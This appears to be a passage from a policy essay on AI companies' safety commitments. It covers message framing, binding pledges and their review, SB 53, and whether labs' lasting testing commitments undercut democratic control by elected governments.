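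A lab can change its wording without changing the content, though. In an experiment on presidential candidates, describing an economic platform in terms of patriotism, family and tradition won more support from conservatives and moderates. Changing how progressive the platform was had little effect. A lab could publish a list of every test it ran under the old wording and the new one, so that outsiders could see whether it had dropped any. It may also be able to describe its work on bias plainly. In the University of Maryland survey that tested arguments for regulation, 84 percent of Republicans favored a government test that would look partly for biased decisions.

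A binding promise can also preserve a mistake. A computation threshold may miss a small but dangerous model if training becomes more efficient, and a compulsory delay could hold back a model that defenders need to patch security flaws. The rewritten pledge therefore fixes who decides and how much notice they give, but leaves the tests in an annex. It should have regular reviews but no expiry date, because a commitment with an expiry date can end without anyone repealing it, as the enhanced health-insurance subsidies did in 2025. A company that has to follow its published framework may also promise less in the first place, and better drafting can't remove this weakness of SB 53.

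### Whether companies should resist elected governments

A deeper objection is that lasting commitments can weaken democratic control. Voters don't elect an AI company's directors. If they elect a government that wants less testing, a company that has tied its policy to auditors, foreign laws and long contracts has partly protected itself from their choice. AFPI made a version of this argument about the military when it criticized Anthropic's "private veto". The public seems to share some of the concern. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between proposals for governing AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, respondents preferred regulation by public authorities to self-regulation by companies.

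A company can test its own product more than the law requires without overriding voters. Carmakers can exceed the federal crash standards, and customers who dislike the price can buy another car. Judge Lin similarly distinguished choosing another supplier from punishing Anthropic. An official's threat also differs from a law, because Congress passes laws in public and courts can review them, while a phone call from the White House may reflect only one official's irritation.

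A lab could write this distinction into its commitment by promising to obey any valid law that forbids or replaces a test, and to publish any informal request to weaken one unless secrecy laws prevent it. That would leave elected governments in charge while making them act openly. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because AI companies also influence the law. Anthropic has paid for election campaigns, and so has OpenAI's president. If a handful of companies build most of the advanced models and also pay to shape the rules for them, voters may have little choice about the models or the rules.
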